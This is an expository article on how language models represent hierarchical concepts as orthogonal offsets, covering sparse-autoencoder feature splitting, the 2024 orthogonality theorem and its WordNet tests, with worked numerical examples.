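# The linear geometry of hierarchical concepts in language models, and whether it explains feature splitting

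## Concept directions, sparse dictionaries and the first reports of splitting, to 2023

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. It computes with vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside such networks, commonly treat a concept as a direction in the space of these vectors. Concepts form hierarchies; for example, every dog is a mammal and every mammal is an animal. One finding about how models represent such hierarchies is feature splitting, which Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic described in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal vectors into interpretable parts. When the autoencoder has more parts to work with, several specific parts tend to replace one broad part. *Learning Multi-Level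 Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a part that responds to punctuation marks and splits into separate parts for question marks, periods and commas.

The other finding, from 2024, is that the vector for a specific concept such as "mammal" appears to be the vector for the broader concept "animal" plus an offset at right angles to it. Both findings are about the step from the general to the specific, so the geometry may cause the splitting. But the geometry may also have little to do with splitting, because the autoencoder's training procedure could produce it on its own.

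### From text to token scores

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) follows the standard description of the transformer, the architecture of most language models. The model first maps each token and its position to a vector, called the embedding. A stack of layers then adds updates to that vector. Attention blocks bring in information from earlier tokens, and MLP blocks (multi-layer perceptrons, plain networks of artificial neurons) transform the vector at each position separately. Researchers call the vector at any point in this computation an activation vector.

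After the last layer the model has a final state *h* for the position where the next token should go. It also holds one vector for every token *w* in its vocabulary, the unembedding vector *u_w*. The score of a token, its logit, is the dot product of the two, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(w \mid \text{text}) = \frac{\exp(h \cdot u_w)}{\sum_{v} \exp(h \cdot u_v)}$$

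The exponential makes every term positive, and the sum over all tokens *v* in the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. For two tokens *a* and *b*, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities is *h* · (*u_a* − *u_b*), so only differences between unembedding vectors affect the output. Adding the same vector to all of them changes no probability, so the model's behaviour does not determine the origin of this space. This matters when measuring the angle between two concepts.

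### Concepts as directions

The idea that directions carry meaning predates the transformer. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that arithmetic on word vectors could track relations between words. For example, the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is close to the vector for "queen". In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) state the general assumption that an activation vector is a weighted sum of fixed directions. Each direction represents a property of the input, such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog", and is multiplied by a value that gives the property's strength.

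The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how closely their directions match. In two dimensions, the dot product of (*a*₁, *a*₂) and (*b*₁, *b*₂) is *a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂. Dividing it by the lengths of both vectors gives the cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles (called orthogonal), and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

Suppose that "animal" sits at (4, 0) and "mammal" at (4, 3). Their lengths are 4 and 5 and their dot product is 16, so the cosine is 16/20 = 0.8. The offset, child minus parent, is (0, 3), and its dot product with (4, 0) is zero. "Mammal" is here its parent plus an orthogonal offset, which is what hierarchical orthogonality asserts about concepts in general. Now put a sibling, "bird", at (4, −3). Its cosine with "mammal" is (16 − 9)/25 = 0.28, yet both siblings reach equally far, 4 units, along the parent's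 direction. Moving from mammal to bird leaves the amount of "animal" alone, and this is the practical appeal of the arrangement. (In two dimensions the offsets of all siblings have to share one line. A model with hundreds or thousands of dimensions has room for many separate ones.)

Angles between the vocabulary's vectors depend on the choice of coordinates. Stretching the vectors along one axis changes the angles, but the model's outputs stay the same if its final states shrink along that axis by the same factor. The 2024 work on hierarchy therefore first applies whitening, a linear change of coordinates that gives the vocabulary's vectors equal variance in every direction.

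Researchers who test claims about parent and child concepts usually take the concepts from WordNet, a lexical database of English from Princeton University. Its unit is the synset, a set of synonyms that share one meaning. The synset for the animal dog contains "dog", "domestic dog" and "Canis familiaris". Each noun synset links to more general and more specific ones. The links upward from dog lead to animal through steps such as canine, carnivore and mammal. WordNet does not match the structure of a language model exactly. A word with several senses belongs to several synsets, but each token has only one unembedding vector. A synset can have two parents; dog, for example, falls under both canine and domestic animal. WordNet also records how lexicographers sort meanings, and a model trained on raw text may sort them differently.

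### Sparse autoencoders

A researcher using WordNet names the concepts in advance and then looks for their vectors, whereas a sparse autoencoder starts from activation vectors and produces a set of directions that nobody has labelled yet.

Many individual neurons respond to unrelated things, which makes them poor candidates for such directions. In the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied, one neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. A space of *n* dimensions holds at most *n* mutually orthogonal directions, so the directions for more than *n* concepts must overlap somewhere, and a reading along one direction picks up a little of those it overlaps with. The resulting error is limited as long as each input contains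 only a few concepts.

A sparse autoencoder uses that last condition. It approximates each activation vector *x* as a bias *b* plus a sum of directions *w_j* with non-negative weights *z_j*, most of which are zero. The directions are the columns of a matrix, the dictionary. A unit *j* with its direction *w_j* and its activation *z_j* is a latent, and the number of latents is the width. The encoder computes the activations in one step: it multiplies *x* by a matrix, adds a bias and sets negative results to zero (the ReLU function). The decoder then adds up the columns. Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimise a loss, here in the form that Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, uses:

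$$L = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\big\|x - b - \sum_j z_j w_j\big\|^2 + 2\lambda \sum_j z_j\Big], \qquad z_j \ge 0, \quad \|w_j\| = 1$$

The squared term is the reconstruction error, averaged over the data. Without it, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, the encoder could produce sparse labels that do not preserve the original activation vector. The other term is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the code's activations multiplied by λ. Without this penalty, a dictionary wider than the activation vector could copy every input exactly using columns with no particular meaning. Every column must have length 1 because longer columns would allow the same reconstruction with smaller activations, and hence a smaller penalty.

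One small calculation gives a feel for the loss. Suppose that *x* − *b* lies exactly along one column and has length *a*. With only that latent active, the loss is (*a* − *z*)² + 2λ*z*. For *a* greater than λ the minimum is at *z* = *a* − λ, where the loss equals 2λ*a* − λ². The activation thus comes out too small by exactly λ, and a vector shorter than λ activates nothing. (This tidy result is what the factor 2 buys. Bricken and colleagues write the penalty with plain λ.)

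The TopK rule is another way to keep few latents active. The autoencoder keeps the *k* largest encoder outputs and sets the rest to zero, so it can do without the L1 penalty. The L1 penalty is ten times as large for a latent with activation 10 as for one with activation 1, whereas under TopK each latent takes up one of the *k* places.

Neither version contains a term for meaning, for hierarchy, or for what the rest of the model does with the activation vector. The training data are only the vectors. If the latents match human concepts, that is a finding about both the data and the loss, and splitting is hard to explain because their contributions are hard to separate.

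### The base64 latent

Bricken and colleagues used about the simplest transformer that still needs this treatment, a single layer with one attention block and one MLP block of 512 neurons. They trained it on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a large public text collection. They then collected 8 billion activation vectors from the MLP neurons and trained autoencoders on them, with widths from 512 to 131,072 latents, or 1 to 256 times the number of neurons. In one series of autoencoders, they kept the L1 coefficient fixed as the width grew, so that differences within the series reflect width and not a change in the penalty.

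Their best-documented case of splitting concerns base64, a scheme that encodes binary data as letters, digits and two symbols. The dictionary with 512 latents has one latent for base64, which seems to fire on every token of a base64 string. The dictionary with 4,096 latents has three, which together seem to fire on the same tokens, and the dictionary with 16,384 has many more.

One of the three latents fires mostly on letters within base64, and another mostly on digits. This distinction helps predict the next token because the tokeniser normally merges two digits in a row into a single token, so a token that consists of one digit is not normally followed by a token that begins with a digit. The digits latent therefore raises the scores of much the same tokens as the letters latent, but raises those of digits far less. The third latent had no obvious rule at first, but it responded strongly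 to the token "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces. On inspection, its top examples all contained stretches that decode to readable ASCII text, while none of the top examples of the other two did. The team had not been looking for different kinds of base64 string, and they counted the unexpected finding in the method's favour.

In a hierarchy of concepts, "digits in base64" is a child of "base64". The hierarchy is an imperfect fit, though, because letters and digits divide the tokens between them, while "encodes ASCII text" is a property of the longer string and can apply to tokens of either kind.

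A second, larger family of latents is similarly untidy. The narrowest dictionary had three latents for tokens in technical writing, including one for the word "the" in mathematical prose, which raised the scores of continuations such as "denominator", "remainder" and "theorem". Wider dictionaries had separate latents for "the" in machine learning (raising "dataset" and "classifier"), in abstract algebra and topology ("quotient", "subgroup") and in gravitation and field theory ("gauge", "Lagrangian"). To relate latents across dictionaries, the team linked two latents if the cosine between their activations, over the tokens where one of them was active, exceeded about 0.4. Latents both split and merged from one width to the next, so the resulting graph was not a tree, and a WordNet-style hierarchy would describe at most part of it.

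Later work often traces splits by comparing directions instead. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) matches each latent in a larger autoencoder to the latent in a smaller one whose dictionary column is closest to its own by cosine similarity. Some latents in the larger dictionary had no close match, so a larger dictionary also adds concepts that the smaller one missed altogether.

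Bricken and colleagues also pooled the columns of the 512-, 4,096- and 16,384-latent dictionaries and plotted their directions with UMAP, which arranges high-dimensional points in a plane so that near neighbours stay near. The base64 latents formed a tight cluster, as did those for Arabic script and for many other contexts. They concluded that similar latents have small angles between their dictionary columns. This contradicted their earlier toy models, in which the directions of different concepts repel one another and end up roughly evenly spaced. They favoured the explanation that related latents have similar effects on the output, which require similar patterns over the neurons. For example, several latents that fire on periods in different contexts would all need to predict a space followed by a capital letter.

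The clustering is consistent with orthogonal offsets but does not establish them. Suppose a parent vector has length *a* and two children have offsets of length *b* that are orthogonal to the parent and to each other. The cosine between the children is then *a*²/(*a*² + *b*²), which is 0.94 for *a* = 4 and *b* = 1, so short orthogonal offsets would produce tight clusters. But any arrangement in which siblings share a large component would look the same on a UMAP plot, and nobody in 2023 measured the angle between a broad latent and the offsets of its successors. These columns also lie in the 512-dimensional space of the MLP neurons, whereas the same model's unembedding vectors have 128 dimensions. The map from the first space to the second is linear apart from a rescaling step, and linear maps do not in general preserve right angles, so offsets that are orthogonal in one space may not be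 orthogonal in the other.

The team also noticed gaps in latents that otherwise looked clean. Their main Arabic-script latent failed to fire on the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and another Arabic latent fired in exactly those places. This was an early example of what researchers from 2024 on call absorption, where a broad latent fails to fire on certain cases and a more specific latent fires instead.

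### Finer concepts, or a product of the objective

Two readings of splitting were open by the end of 2023, and Bricken and colleagues discussed both.

On one reading, the finer latents were in the model all along. The team conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an idealised set of latents, which form clusters of similar latents. A narrow dictionary has too few latents to represent each one separately, so it covers them with fewer, less specific ones. If so, width sets the level of detail, the choice of width matters less than it might seem to, and a narrow dictionary is a fair summary of a wide one. Work on other models seemed to support this. According to Shi and colleagues, Cunningham and colleagues found an apostrophe latent that divided into variants for different contexts, and interpreted the variants as finer units of meaning.

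On the other reading, the training objective produces the finer latents. One of the wider dictionaries illustrates this concern, with a hundred or so latents for "the" in different contexts. A model could represent "the in physics" as one direction for "the" plus one for physics (a compositional code), or as a single direction for the combination (a local code). The L1 penalty favors local codes because they are sparser, with one latent firing where a compositional code needs two. A dictionary might therefore learn a latent for the combination even if the model uses a compositional code, and the team conceded that their penalty might favor local codes too strongly.

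They nevertheless expected the model itself to use local codes to some extent, because of how the softmax turns token scores into predictions. If "the" and physics contribute separately, a token's score is the sum of its support from each, so no token can get an extra boost only when both are present. A direction for the combination could supply that boost, which would help a model that needs sharper predictions than such sums allow.

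The argument shows that a local code would be useful, but not that the model has one. The split latents make distinct predictions, but they could do so without a local code. If the model's vector for "the in physics" were just the sum of two directions, a latent fitted to that sum would still raise the scores of physics nouns. A second transformer, with a different random seed, yielded a base64 latent whose activations correlate at 0.85 with those of the letters latent in the original. This is good evidence that such latents are no accident of one training run, but both dictionaries were trained on the same objective, so any artefact of that objective would appear in both. Wider dictionaries also preserved more of the model's behaviour. Replacing the MLP activations with the autoencoder's output kept 79% of the MLP block's contribution to prediction at 4,096 latents and 94.5% at 131,072.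 Wider dictionaries would reconstruct better if they uncovered real concepts, but also if they only divided the same concepts more finely.

The two readings can both be true, of different splits. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) separates desirable splitting, which introduces a new conceptual distinction, from splitting that does not. In its toy example, two latents are enough to represent two yes-or-no concepts that sometimes occur together. Using three mutually exclusive latents instead (one for each concept alone and one for both together) always lowers the average number of active latents but adds no information. Dorrell goes further, arguing that dictionary learning cannot avoid splitting hierarchies and that the base64 result is therefore not evidence against hierarchies inside the network.

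This pressure appears in the example with "animal" at (4, 0) and "mammal" at (4, 3). A dictionary could have one column along the parent, (1, 0), and one along the offset, (0, 1). Reconstructing "mammal" exactly would then take activations of 4 and 3, at a penalty of 14λ. A single column along "mammal" itself, (0.8, 0.6), reconstructs it exactly with an activation of 5, at a penalty of 10λ. The model's vector still contains the orthogonal offset, but a dictionary with a spare latent lowers its loss by not separating the offset from the parent.

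## The 2024 theorem that a child concept is its parent plus an orthogonal offset

The example with "animal" at (4, 0) and "mammal" at (4, 3) assumed a right angle between the parent and the offset. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* that language models should have this right angle. They specified what a vector must do to count as the model's vector for a concept such as "animal", then proved that if a parent and its child both have such vectors, the child's offset is orthogonal to the parent. The proof also needs a way to measure angles, which three of the four researchers had worked out in 2023.

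### An inner product for concepts

An inner product is a rule, such as the dot product, that assigns a number to any two vectors and so defines lengths and angles. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) looked for one that suits language models. They worked with concepts that have two values and matching pairs of words, such as male and female, which have the pairs "man" and "woman", and "king" and "queen".

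Such a concept has two vectors in the model. The token-side vector is the direction from the unembedding vector of "king" to that of "queen", and likewise for the other pairs. Adding the context-side vector to the final state *h* favours "queen" over "king" without affecting unrelated concepts, such as the output language. The two vectors may point in different directions in the model's own coordinates.

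Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary while the other stays fixed. Sex and the choice between English and French are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. The choice between English and French and the choice between English and Russian are not separable, because a word cannot be both French and Russian. A causal inner product is any inner product under which all pairs of causally separable concepts are orthogonal.

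The 2023 paper needed a principle like this because training does not single out an inner product. Just as we can stretch one axis and adjust the final states to match, we can multiply every unembedding vector by any invertible matrix *A* and every final state by the inverse of its transpose without changing any probabilities. However, this can change the angles between unembedding vectors almost arbitrarily. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) generalizes this point. It treats the hypothesis that concepts are directions as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same. A claim about right angles only makes sense in a version that distinguishes between coordinate systems with identical outputs.

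Under a causal inner product, the token-side and context-side vectors of a concept are the same if there are enough separable concepts to span the space. After the corresponding change of coordinates, final states and unembedding vectors can share one space in which the inner product is the ordinary dot product. Later theoretical work, such as *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026), starts from this change of coordinates.

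Finding the inner product directly would take the vectors of a very large number of concepts. Park and colleagues found a shortcut in an assumption about the vocabulary: if one draws a word at random from the vocabulary (not from running text, where men may turn up more often in one language than in another), learning that it is French reveals little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. More precisely, the scores of a random word on two separable concepts are uncorrelated. This leads to whitening:

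$$g_y = \mathrm{Cov}(u)^{-1/2}\,(u_y-\bar u), \qquad \ell = \mathrm{Cov}(u)^{1/2}\,h$$

Here *ū* is the mean of the unembedding vectors and Cov(*u*) is their covariance matrix. The whitened vectors *g_y* have identity covariance. For any two fixed vectors *a* and *b*, the covariance of the scores *a* · *g_y* and *b* · *g_y* over the vocabulary is therefore *a* · *b*, so the scores are uncorrelated exactly when *a* and *b* are orthogonal.

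Whitening is only one of many ways to choose the inner product, though. In *d* dimensions an inner product has *d*(*d* − 1)/2 + *d* free parameters, and the orthogonality of *d* separable concepts fixes only *d*(*d* − 1)/2 of them. The 2023 paper sets the other *d* to their simplest value and acknowledges that this choice has no principled basis. Separable concepts stay orthogonal whatever the choice, but a parent and its offset are not separable, so the angle between them can depend on it.

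The estimate did reasonably well on LLaMA-2, a model from Meta with 7 billion parameters. Most pairs of the 27 concepts were close to orthogonal after whitening, and the exceptions mostly made sense. For example, capitalisation overlapped with several of the language pairs, and German, unlike English, capitalises all nouns. One concept, the relation of a thing to its part, did not seem to have a direction. The context-side vectors also worked as predicted. After the text "Long live the", the model's top choice was "king". When the team added 0.2 times the male-to-female vector to the final state, the top choice became "queen", and at 0.3 times, "king" was no longer in the top five. Adding this vector did not change the odds of "King" against "king".

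### What the "animal" vector must leave unchanged

"Animal" does not fit the 2023 scheme because no natural word pairs differ only in whether they name an animal, as "king" and "queen" differ only in gender. In 2024, Park and colleagues therefore described a concept by the set of tokens that fall under it. The set for "mammal" includes "dog", "cats" and "Tiger". One concept is a child or more distant descendant of another if its token set lies inside the other's.

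The old requirement for a context-side vector was that adding it must make the concept more probable without changing the probabilities of causally separable concepts. This is too weak for hierarchies. "Mammal or bird" cannot vary freely while "animal" is held at "no", so the two concepts are not causally separable. A vector that made all animals more likely but favoured mammals over birds would therefore meet the requirement, even though it would mix "animal" with "mammal".

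The 2024 definition closes this gap. A vector represents "animal" only if adding any positive multiple of it to any final state raises the probability of animal words. The addition must also leave unchanged both separable concepts and all contrasts within the hierarchy below "animal". *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* calls this second requirement causal selectivity.

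Suppose that after some text a model assigns 20% probability to mammal words, 10% to bird words and 70% to other words. Adding a suitable multiple of the animal vector might multiply the weight of every animal word by four before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 100%. Mammal words then have 42%, bird words 21% and other words 37%. Mammal words have become more probable, as they should when the topic shifts to animals, but the odds of a mammal word against a bird word are still two to one.

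### How a direction gets a length

In the new coordinates, the log odds of one token against another are ℓ · (*g*₁ − *g*₀). Adding α times a vector *v* to the final state changes them by

$$\alpha\, v\cdot(g_1-g_0)$$

whatever the text was. If both tokens are animal words, the definition requires this change to be zero, so *v* has the same dot product with both. The proof applies this to every pair of animal words and treats even "cat or dog" as a contrast that must not move. The same holds for two words that are both not animals. For an animal word against any other word the change must be positive. The dot products with *v* can therefore take only two values across the entire vocabulary, a higher one for all animal words and a lower one for everything else.

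The origin of the space is still free, so one can shift it until the lower value is zero. Let *v* have length 1 and call the higher value *b*. Park and colleagues now define the vector for "animal" as *b* times *v*. Its length is *b*, and its dot product with every animal word is *b*², the square of its length. Choe, Veitch and colleagues (2025), in the conference talk on the paper, state the prediction as a ratio that one can check word by word:

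$$\frac{p\cdot g_y}{\|p\|^2} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } y \text{ is an animal word}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The perpendicular from any animal word to the line through *p* meets that line at the tip of *p*. What follows depends on the length of *p* as well as its direction. Under the 2023 definition, any positive multiple of a concept's vector represented the concept equally well, so subtracting "animal" from "mammal" had no definite result.

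Each concept may need its own shift of the origin. A single origin works for *d* concepts if their vectors are linearly independent, because it then has to satisfy *d* independent linear equations in *d* unknowns. In practice the team centred the vectors on the vocabulary mean. Most words don't belong to any given category, such as animals or mammals, so this puts the average score on a concept close to zero.

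### The orthogonality theorem and its proof

The theorem was Theorem 6 in the paper's first version, from June 2024. In the ICLR 2025 conference version, its first part became a separate corollary and the other parts became Theorem 8. Each part assumes that every concept it mentions has a vector in the sense just defined.

| June 2024 | ICLR 2025 | Statement | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6(a) | Corollary 6 | The difference between two concepts' vectors represents the contrast between them | *bird* − *mammal* shifts the odds from mammals to birds |
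| 6(b) | 8(a) | A parent is orthogonal to its child's offset | *animal* ⊥ *mammal* − *animal* |
| 6(c) | 8(b) | A parent is orthogonal to the difference between two of its children | *animal* ⊥ *bird* − *mammal* |
| 6(d) | 8(c) | The difference between two concepts is orthogonal to the difference between two children of one of them | *animal* − *plant* ⊥ *bird* − *mammal* |
| 6(e) | 8(d) | Successive offsets down one line of descent are orthogonal | *mammal* − *animal* ⊥ *dog* − *mammal* |

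To prove that a parent is orthogonal to its child's offset, let *p* be the vector for "animal" and *c* the vector for "mammal". The dot products of the offset with the vocabulary follow from the constants above:

$$(c-p)\cdot g_y=\begin{cases}\|c\|^2-\|p\|^2 & \text{for mammal words}\\ -\|p\|^2 & \text{for other animal words}\\ 0 & \text{for all other words}\end{cases}$$

Adding the offset to a final state raises the log odds of a mammal word against any other animal word by the squared length of *c*, but does not change the odds within any of the three groups. The offset therefore represents the concept that contrasts mammals with all other animals. This contrast lies entirely within "animal", so by the definition adding *p* cannot change it. Under a causal inner product, a vector that has no effect on a concept is orthogonal to that concept's vector, so *p* · (*c* − *p*) = 0.

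The last step depends on the inner product, as a small example shows. In this example, every mammal word is at (1, 1), every bird word is at (1, −1) and all other words are at (0, 0). The vector for "animal" is then (1, 0), the vector for "mammal" is (1, 1), and the offset (0, 1) is orthogonal to the parent. If we move each point (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + *y*, *y*) and adjust the final states so that no probability changes, mammal words are at (2, 1) and bird words are at (0, −1). The vectors with the required constants become (0.5, −0.5) for "animal" and (2, 0) for "mammal". The offset is now (1.5, 0.5), and its cosine with the parent is 0.45, so the two are no longer orthogonal even though every condition on odds still holds.

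The 2023 definition of a causal inner product covers only separable concepts, and "animal" is not separable from the contrast between mammals and other animals. The proof thus extends the property to a new kind of pair. In whitened coordinates, though, one can check the result without this extension. The dot product *p* · *c* equals the covariance of the two concepts' scores over the vocabulary. Suppose that animal words make up a fraction *a* of the vocabulary and mammal words a fraction *m*. Working out the variances and the covariance from the constants gives

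$$p\cdot c=\|p\|^2\,\frac{1-a}{1-m}$$

If animal words make up 1% of the vocabulary and mammal words 0.4%, *p* · *c* is 0.994 times the squared length of *p*. When categories are small, whitening therefore yields the theorem almost exactly. Given vectors with exact constants, the only fact about the two concepts needed for the right angle is that every mammal word is also an animal word.

### The parent's share in each child

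Rearranging *p* · (*c* − *p*) = 0 gives *p* · *c* = ‖*p*‖². The projection of the child onto the parent's direction is the parent itself. Every child, whether mammal, bird or fish, contains the same amount of the animal direction, and it is the amount that "animal" has. Dividing by the two lengths gives the cosine:

$$\cos(c,p)=\frac{p\cdot c}{\|p\|\,\|c\|}=\frac{\|p\|}{\|c\|}$$

A child's vector is always longer than its parent's, because its squared length is the sum of the squared lengths of the parent and the offset. The angle between parent and child depends only on the ratio of their lengths.

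The other parts follow quickly. If two children have the same dot product with *p*, their difference has a dot product of zero with it. For *animal* − *plant* one also needs *plant* to be orthogonal to *bird* − *mammal*, which follows from the same reasoning because adding "plant" must not change the odds of mammal against bird either. For three generations *p*, *c* and *e* (animal, mammal, dog), multiplying out gives

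$$(c-p)\cdot(e-c)=p\cdot c-\|p\|^2+c\cdot e-\|c\|^2-p\cdot e+\|p\|^2=0$$

since *p* · *c* and *p* · *e* both equal ‖*p*‖² and *c* · *e* equals ‖*c*‖². The squared lengths therefore add up along a line of descent. If "animal" and the two offsets below it all have length 1, "dog" has length √3. Its cosine is 0.82 with "mammal" and 0.58 with "animal", so similarity to an ancestor falls gradually with each step down.

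The theorem does not determine the angle between the offsets of two sibling concepts. Mammals and birds might differ from "animal" in unrelated ways, which would make their offsets orthogonal, or in opposing ways, which would give their offsets a negative cosine similarity.

### Sibling categories as a simplex

A second theorem in the first version shows that the vectors of *k* mutually exclusive sibling concepts, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, are the corners of a simplex if the model can produce any probability distribution over them. A simplex generalises the triangle to other dimensions, so three siblings form a triangle and four form a tetrahedron. In the conference version, Park and colleagues moved this result to an appendix and emphasised a broader notion, the polytope. A polytope is the shape spanned by the vectors of any set of categories, even an arbitrary set such as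 dog, sandwich and running.

The proof starts with three siblings. If their vectors form a triangle, moving towards the third vector, perpendicular to the side joining the first two, makes the third sibling more probable without changing the odds between the first two. If the vectors lay on one line, no movement along it could do this. The argument extends to more siblings one at a time.

The constant dot products give an even shorter proof that the vectors for sibling concepts form a simplex. A bird word has a positive dot product with the vector for "bird" and a dot product of zero with the vectors for the sibling concepts. No linear combination of the siblings' vectors can therefore equal the bird vector. The same argument applies to each sibling, so the vectors are linearly independent. Linearly independent vectors always form a simplex, though its sides may have different lengths.

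Independence also means that a space of *d* dimensions can hold exact vectors for at most *d* mutually exclusive concepts. Gemma-2B, the Google model used in the main tests, has 2,048 dimensions and a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, so exact vectors may exist for broad categories but cannot exist for every word. Once a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, the constants can hold only approximately.

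Together, the two theorems give the paper's picture, in which the triangle for mammal, bird and fish lies in a plane orthogonal to the "animal" vector, at a distance from the origin equal to that vector's length. If one of these three concepts has children, they form another simplex in further orthogonal dimensions.

### A worked example with three children

The simplest symmetrical case has a parent *p* of length 1 and three children. Their offsets have length 1, lie in the plane at right angles to *p*, and are 120 degrees apart. In coordinates,

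$$p=(1,0,0),\quad o_1=(0,1,0),\quad o_2=\left(0,-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\quad o_3=\left(0,-\tfrac12,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

and each child is *p* plus one of the offsets. The offsets sum to zero, so the parent is the average of its children. Each child has length √2, and its cosine with the parent is 1/√2, or 0.71. The dot product of two siblings is 1 from the shared parent and −0.5 from the offsets, 0.5 in total. Dividing by the product of their lengths, which is 2, gives a cosine of 0.25. The cosine between two offsets is −0.5.

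The siblings thus look mildly similar because they share a parent, although what distinguishes them pulls in opposing directions. Subtracting the parent turns a positive cosine into a negative one. How similar siblings look depends on the length of the offsets, which the orthogonality theorem does not fix:

| Offset length (parent = 1) | Child and parent | Two siblings | Two offsets |
|---|---|---|---|
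| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.70 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| √2 | 0.58 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.45 | −0.2 | −0.5 |

All four rows satisfy the orthogonality theorem, but only the third matches the exact constants. A word that belongs to the first child has a dot product of ‖*c*‖² with that child's vector and zero with the other two. Its dot product with their average, the parent, is then ‖*c*‖²/3. This must equal the parent's squared length, which is 1, so the child's length must be √3 and the offset's √2. The constants therefore cannot all hold exactly in the example with offsets of length 1.

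More generally, if sibling concepts had exact vectors and the coordinates were whitened, their cosine would be zero or slightly negative. No word is both a mammal and a bird, so the two scores have a slightly negative covariance over the vocabulary, and in whitened coordinates this covariance is the dot product. Park and colleagues nevertheless expect a substantial positive cosine between "mammal" and "bird" because both contain "animal", but opposing offsets can cancel that shared component. A positive cosine would mean that bird words score above average on the mammal vector, whereas under the exact theory they score the same as words for furniture. Such a departure from the theory is plausible in a trained model, and would make the case with offsets of length 1 more realistic than the exact one.

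### What the theorem assumes

Every part of the theorem assumes that the vectors exist. The paper does not try to show that training produces them, and it describes exact ones as unlikely. According to the paper, the dot products of animal words with the animal vector should vary around the predicted constant, but by little enough that animal words stay well separated from other words.

Given the vectors, orthogonality follows from requiring that a concept's vector have no side effects. A vector that made animals more likely and also favoured mammals could be useful to a model, but it would not count as the vector for "animal". The theorem therefore specifies which vectors count as concept vectors, but does not identify any pressure in training that would push a model towards them. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) objects that the 2024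 paper postulates orthogonality from what representations ought to do, and looks for the cause in the statistics of text instead.

The theory also covers only the last step of the computation, where the softmax links final states to single tokens. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that this excludes concepts whose names span several tokens, such as Babe Ruth, an instance of a baseball player. Park and colleagues list the geometry of the inner layers as an open question, because whitening the unembedding vectors gives an inner product only for the final layer. They still suggest that sparse autoencoders would separate concepts more cleanly if they extracted the parent and the offsets rather than whole child vectors.

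The theorem describes ideal vectors, and experiments are needed to tell whether a trained model has vectors close to them. The paper estimated vectors for several hundred WordNet synsets in Gemma-2B and found that the cosines between parent vectors and offsets were close to zero.

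## The WordNet measurements and the dispute over them, 2024 to 2025

Park and colleagues' paper containing the orthogonality theorem won a best-paper award at a 2024 workshop on mechanistic interpretability, and ICLR 2025 chose it for an oral presentation, as it did with only 1.8% of submissions. But in 2024 critics ran the paper's code on lists of nonsense words and got plots that looked much the same. If any nested word lists produce right angles in 2,048 dimensions, the measurements are little evidence about language models and no evidence that geometry causes feature splitting.

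### Word lists for 957 concepts

In the 2024 theory, a concept corresponds to a set of tokens, so testing it requires a word list for each concept. The team's list for each WordNet synset included all the words in the synsets below it, so "dog" was on the lists for both mammal and animal. They added plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms, and used only tokens that begin with a space, because these stand for words with their full meaning. They kept the 593 noun synsets and 364 verb synsets that had at least 50 words in Gemma-2B's vocabulary.

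The team simplified the WordNet hierarchy by using only one parent where a synset had several, and by merging a parent with its child where it had only one. The part of the hierarchy under "animal" then had 15 synsets, some with names like "chordate" and "gallinaceous bird" (chickens, turkeys and their relatives). The team wanted more familiar categories for the paper's illustrations, so they had ChatGPT write word lists for plants and for six kinds of animal (mammal, bird, fish, reptile, amphibian and insect) and checked the lists by hand.

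### Estimating a vector from a few dozen words

A good estimate of the "animal" vector should separate animal words from the rest of the vocabulary while keeping their own scores close together, as the theory requires. Linear discriminant analysis is a standard method for this kind of problem, and the team used a variant of it. Let *m* be the mean of the whitened vectors of a concept's words and *S* their covariance matrix. The estimated direction *d* and the estimated concept vector *v* are

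$$d=\frac{S^{\dagger}m}{\|S^{\dagger}m\|},\qquad v=(d\cdot m)\,d$$

where the dagger marks a pseudo-inverse, a substitute for the inverse that exists for every matrix.

Suppose the words' vectors have mean (1, 1) and variance 1 along the first axis and 0.25 along the second, with no correlation. Multiplying the mean by the inverse covariance gives (1, 4), so the estimate leans towards the second axis, along which the words vary less. This suits hierarchies because animal words differ a great deal along the direction that separates mammals from birds, and the estimator gives that direction little weight in the vector for "animal".

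Fifty words are too few to estimate the covariance matrix directly, because their sample covariance has rank 49 at most in a space of 2,048 dimensions. Park and colleagues therefore used the Ledoit-Wolf estimator, which blends the sample covariance with a multiple of the identity matrix. Stronger blending brings the estimated direction closer to that of the plain mean, and they describe the two directions as similar. When they used the plain mean as the estimator instead, individual words scattered more widely around the predicted values.

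The length of *v* makes the ratio (*v* · *g_y*)/‖*v*‖² average exactly 1 over the words used to estimate *v*, because *v* · *m* and ‖*v*‖² both equal (*d* · *m*)². The theory also predicts a ratio of 1, so the prediction can only fail on words left out of the estimate.

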